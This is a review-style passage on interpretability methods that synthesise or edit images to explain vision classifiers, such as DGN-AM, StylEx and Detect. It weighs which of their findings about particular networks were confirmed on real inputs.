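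Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, place all these methods in one framework. They argue that hand-written penalties leave artefacts and that text prompts are a bottleneck, because a prompt cannot pass on everything a unit responds to. They list VITAL with the methods that maximise an activation, although its objective does something else, so that criticism fits it poorly. Their own method guides the denoising with the unit's activation and uses no prompt. If $p(x)$ is the distribution of natural images and $s(x)$ the activation, it aims to draw pictures from

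$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the activation counts. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to $p$. In a test with artificial two-dimensional data, it differed from $p$ by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, while keeping only points above a threshold gave a difference of 0.42 at the same average activation.

Even perfect sampling from $q$ would not remove the prior's associations. Suppose that 80% of a diffusion model's mower pictures show grass and 20% show gravel, and that the classifier's score is 1 point higher on gravel. With $\beta = 1$, the share of grass in the optimised pictures is

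$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2e} \approx 0.60$$

Most of the pictures still show grass, although this classifier responds more strongly to gravel. This is visible only when the pictures are compared with the unoptimised ones, 80% of which showed grass.

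## What the images have shown about particular classifiers

Researchers got the best-supported findings about particular networks by noticing something odd in the synthetic images and then altering real inputs to see whether it affected the network's output. Nguyen and colleagues did this for a video classifier and a captioning network. Researchers who later studied medical images and faces proposed many more hypotheses but tested few of them on real inputs.

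### A video classifier and the order of frames

In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues applied DGN-AM to LRCN, a network that assigns a video to one of the 101 human actions in UCF-101. Its convolutional network extracts features from each frame, and its recurrent network combines them by carrying information from one frame to the next. For each action, they synthesised a video of 160 frames, the same length as the training videos. The frames suited the action but did not follow on from one another. The basketball video, for example, looked like unrelated pictures of a game.

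This suggested that frame order contributes little to the score. The synthetic videos were weak evidence by themselves, because the generator produces single images and nothing in it favours smooth movement. A classifier that responded slightly to motion might have led to similar frames.

The researchers then shuffled all the frames of real videos, and the network's decisions did not change substantially. They don't report how many videos received a new label, but the test shows that LRCN classifies these videos mainly by the content of individual frames. The network may still be able to use frame order but not need it here, since a single frame of a basketball court may be enough to pick out one action from 101. Videos of people opening or closing doors would be a harder test, because only the order of the frames distinguishes the two actions.

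### A captioning network and the missing bird

A captioning network writes a sentence about a picture, so the search looks for an image that produces a chosen sentence instead of a high class score. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make such a network write "A bird is sitting on a branch". They got branches and trees, but no birds. The generator can draw birds, since bramblings were among the classes it drew most reliably, so the result suggests that branches alone were enough to produce the caption.

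In the test on real inputs, the researchers took a photograph of a bird on a branch, which the network captioned correctly, and removed the bird with Photoshop. The new caption still mentioned a bird. The original photograph could not have shown whether the network was responding to the bird or to the branch, because the caption would have been correct either way.

The test shows that the bird was unnecessary in this photograph, but not how often the same mistake occurs. The mistake may come from the part of the network that analyses the picture, which could be confusing branches with birds, or from the part that writes the sentence, which could have learned that the two words usually occur together. Testing photographs of birds on bare ground would show whether a bird is enough without a branch.

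### Swapped colour channels

The survey also presents activation maximisation as a debugging tool. Nguyen and colleagues describe a hypothetical fault in a classifier's software that reorders the colour channels from red-green-blue to blue-red-green before the picture reaches the network. A red pixel with the values (200, 30, 30) becomes (30, 200, 30), which is green. Accuracy might not reveal the fault, because a network trained on such pictures can learn to recognise green tomatoes. The synthetic images, however, had the swapped colours.

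The researchers introduced this fault themselves in the experiment with damaged photographs that produced these images, so the images did not reveal an unknown fault that could be confirmed with real inputs.

DGN-AM would expose the imagined fault only if the generator feeds the network directly, after the faulty step. If the search instead sends its images through the faulty software, the software swaps their colours too, and the highest-scoring images should have natural colours before the swap. A simpler check is to measure the network's accuracy on real photographs with the colour channels in each of the six possible orders. If the usual order is not the most accurate, something is wrong with the colour handling.

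### Tissue images drawn with two labels

The medical studies use generators in other ways. Dolezal and colleagues compare the two pictures that StyleGAN2 generates from one seed, one per class label, instead of searching for a code with a high score. They use the classifier only to select the seeds, so the difference between the two pictures shows what the generator has learned about the labels. The classifier may respond to only part of that difference.

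Pathologists described the differences for four kinds of tumour. The last column gives the classifier's AUROC on slides from another source. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random slide of one class above a random slide of the other, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Tumour and distinction | What the paired images showed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Lung, two types of cancer | glands and finger-like projections in one type, keratin and bridges between cells in the other | 0.98 |
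| Breast, oestrogen receptor status | more immune cells, dead tissue and abnormal growth in receptor-negative tumours | 0.81 |
| Head and neck, papillomavirus status | more keratin and more varied nuclei without the virus, more inflammation and smaller, more uniform nuclei with it | 0.83 |
| Thyroid, two patterns of gene activity | finger-like projections, scarring and irregular nuclei in one pattern, more regular follicles in the other | 0.97 |

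Most of these differences match what pathologists already knew. Some lung pairs contained no tumour and differed only in the amount of dead tissue or in an orange tint in the surrounding tissue.

One thyroid example shows that a classifier does not necessarily use a visible difference between the labels. The researchers started with an image of the second gene pattern and gave the label for the first pattern to only some of the generator's layers. Changing the label in layers 4 to 6 altered the size and shape of the follicles but did not move the classifier's score towards the first pattern. Changing it in layers 7 to 9 made the nuclei slightly paler inside and the tissue pinker, and the score did move towards the first pattern. An observer comparing the two complete images would probably have noticed the follicles first.

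The AUROC figures show that the classifiers work on real slides, but not which features they use. The closest thing to a test of the features was a set of heat maps for 12 real thyroid images, marking the pixels that most influenced the prediction. The maps highlighted irregular nuclei and dense cell bodies, in line with the synthetic images. They showed little about larger structures such as the finger-like projections, so the role of those structures remains untested.

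Dolezal and colleagues also tested the images as a teaching tool. Six trainee pathologists attended a lecture on thyroid tumours and then classified 96 real images. After a one-hour session with synthetic pairs, videos that changed gradually from one class to the other, and an interactive generator, they classified 96 images from different tumours. Their accuracy rose from 72.7% to 79.0% (p = 0.021), or about six more correct answers each. It rose from 74.3% to 83.0% on images for which the classifier was confident, and from 70.8% to 75.0% on the others, though the second rise could be due to chance (p = 0.132).

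The trainees improved on real images, but the cause is uncertain. No comparison group spent the hour on real photographs, and the researchers say they could not separate the effect of the synthetic images from that of seeing the material again. The classifier had also labelled all the test images correctly, so the study did not cover images it gets wrong.

*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (2026) uses a diffusion model to alter tissue images and checks the results with other classifiers. Three independent classifiers all shifted their predictions in the intended direction, so the effect is less likely to come from a quirk of one classifier. But the altered images are still synthetic, and in model inversion, a second classifier accepted most of the faces that did not resemble their target.

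### Leaves and retinas in StylEx

StylEx redraws a given photograph with one style value changed, rather than searching for a new image. To choose the values, it raises and lowers each one on many images and keeps the one with the largest average effect on the classifier's output. It then sets aside the images that this value explains and repeats the process on the rest, so the later values can reveal features that matter only for some images.

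The edits showed rot for a classifier of healthy and sick leaves. For a classifier of diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the retina, they showed hard exudates, the yellowish deposits that doctors use as a sign of the disease. Lang and Mosseri (2022) describe both findings in *Introducing StylEx* and stress that the method "explains a classifier, not reality". An edit that raises the "sick" score shows what changes the leaf classifier's output, whether or not that feature is related to disease.

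*Explaining in Style* tested whether people could recognise the edits. Participants saw two animations of the same edit on different images, then chose which of two further animations showed that edit again, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper compared its method with that of Wu and colleagues, which picks style values from an ordinary StyleGAN2.

| Classifier's task | StylEx | Wu and colleagues |
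|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender of a face | 96.0% | 78.3% |
| Perceived age of a face | 98.3% | 85.0% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.6% | 91.0% |
| Cats or dogs | 93.3% | 65.0% |

In a second test, other participants described edits to faces, cats and dogs in one to four words. For all but one of the StylEx edits, their descriptions had a word in common. Everyone mentioned glasses for the edit that most affected perceived age.

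The leaf results show that how easily people recognise an edit is a poor guide to how much it affects the classifier. People recognised the two methods' edits about equally well, but StylEx's edits reversed the classifier's decision for 91.2% of leaf images and the other method's for only 14.6%. The recognition test did not include retinal images, where the features are hardest for a layperson to see.

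No test compared unedited photographs with and without the features. The leaf and retina findings are plausible because they agree with known signs of disease, but *Explaining in Style* shows only that adding these signs changes the classifier's output on redrawn images. Later diffusion models produce more convincing edits. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025), eye specialists could hardly tell altered retinal images from real ones. More realistic edits are easier to judge, but they don't replace a comparison of unedited photographs.

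### Eyeliner and low haemoglobin

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied StylEx to eight classifiers of eye photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays. Doctors, engineers and social scientists then discussed what each edit showed and why it might affect the prediction.

Several edits showed familiar signs, such as the spokes of a cataract or an enlarged heart. Others pointed to problems in the data. Thicker eyeliner raised both the network's predicted chance of low haemoglobin and its predicted chance that the person was female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the network was using make-up as a sign of sex. The exposure of chest X-rays affected whether the classifier labelled them abnormal, although the paper is inconsistent about whether overexposure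 or underexposure raised the abnormality score.

A thicker pale ring around the cornea lowered the predicted chance of poor blood-sugar control. This was surprising, because both the ring and high blood sugar become more common with age. One explanation is that the photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remain tend to be healthier. The researchers plotted blood sugar and eye disease by age in the original data, and the results supported this explanation. The plots help explain why the association exists in the data, but they do not show whether the classifier relies on the ring in real photographs.

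Lang and colleagues present the findings as hypotheses and say that the method cannot establish causes. Some of the classifiers were weak, with AUROCs of 0.70 for blood-sugar control and 0.71 for smoking, against a target of about 0.8. One expert per field chose which edits the panel would discuss, partly by how clear and physiologically plausible they looked. This would tend to leave out strange edits, which may be the ones that reveal a classifier's mistakes.

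### Detect and the search for spurious features

*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) automates the whole procedure, including the interpretation. Its system, Detect, generates a random image with StyleGAN2 and computes how the classifier's logit responds to each style value. It selects the values with the largest effect and changes them one at a time by a fixed amount, in the direction that should lower the logit. If the logit falls by more than 40%, the value counts as influential.

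A vision-language model then receives the original picture, the altered one and a map of the difference. If the classifier detects glasses, for example, the vision-language model judges whether the glasses changed. The majority answer across several faces determines whether the style value is relevant to the task. A style value that influences the classifier but changes something other than the glasses is spurious.

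The main test compared two glasses classifiers with nearly equal accuracy. One was a ResNet-50 with all its layers trained for the task, and the other was SWAG, a vision transformer with only its final layers trained for it.

| | ResNet-50 | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on real photographs | 99.70% | 99.17% |
| Relevant style values | 68 | 39 |
| Spurious style values | 36 | 56 |
| Relevant share of style values | 65% | 41% |
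| Altered pictures with a relevant change | 329 of 415 | 55 of 168 |

SWAG's spurious features included face width, lighting and exposure, while ResNet-50's included eyebrow height, clothing and the style of the frames. A car detector's spurious features included colour saturation and a bronze tint. The relevant and spurious values add up to more than the 94 and 60 values the paper lists as selected, so some may have been counted as both relevant and spurious. The count of pictures does not have this problem and shows an even larger gap between the classifiers, 79% against 33%.

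The images suggest that the two classifiers reach similar accuracy in different ways, but they could exaggerate the reliance on spurious features for three reasons. StyleGAN2's style values are not perfectly separate, so a change labelled "eyebrow height" may also alter the glasses slightly. Frame style is arguably part of the glasses rather than a spurious feature. Finally, a large fall in the logit need not affect the decision. A change that lowers the logit from 10 to 6 counts as influential, but it lowers the probability of glasses only from 99.995% to 99.75%.

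Chen and colleagues also made heat maps for real test photographs, but these provide limited evidence. They mostly highlighted the area around the glasses, where a highlight could reflect a response to either the frames or the eyebrows. The researchers then retrained the final layer of ResNet-50 on a mixture of 80% real photographs and 20% corrected synthetic ones. Accuracy on new synthetic pictures near the classifier's decision boundary rose from 93.5% to 100%, while accuracy on real photographs stayed at 99.7%.

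The retraining did no harm, but it gave no measurable benefit on real photographs, since only 0.3% of them were misclassified and there was little room for improvement. A better test would use photographs with the suspected features in unusual combinations, such as people in glasses under harsh light. Retraining did help in DEXTER's bird experiment, which used photographs with unusual backgrounds.

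### Which claims real inputs support

| Case | Suggestion from the images | Check on real inputs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video classifier | frame order matters little | shuffled frames | confirmed, but without figures |
| Captioning network | branches are enough for "bird" | bird removed from a photograph | confirmed for one photograph |
| Colour channels | the network learned swapped colours | none needed | a planted fault, correctly shown |
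| Histology | nuclei and tissue structure separate the classes | heat maps for 12 images | partly supported for nuclei |
| StylEx, leaves and retinas | rot and hard exudates matter | none beyond agreement with known signs | plausible |
| StylEx, eyeliner | make-up raises the low-haemoglobin score | none | hypothesis |
| Detect | eyebrows, lighting and other irrelevant features matter | heat maps and accuracy after retraining | rests on synthetic images |

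The two confirmed claims have the least detailed measurements behind them, while the studies with the most numbers mainly measured synthetic images. One reason is that shuffling frames or erasing a bird is easy, but changing only the height of someone's eyebrows is difficult without a generator, which makes the edited picture synthetic too.

Some of the untested claims would be easy to check. For example, researchers could photograph the same people with and without eyeliner, minutes apart, so that their haemoglobin levels would be the same. If the classifier's prediction rose with the eyeliner, the make-up would have to be the cause.
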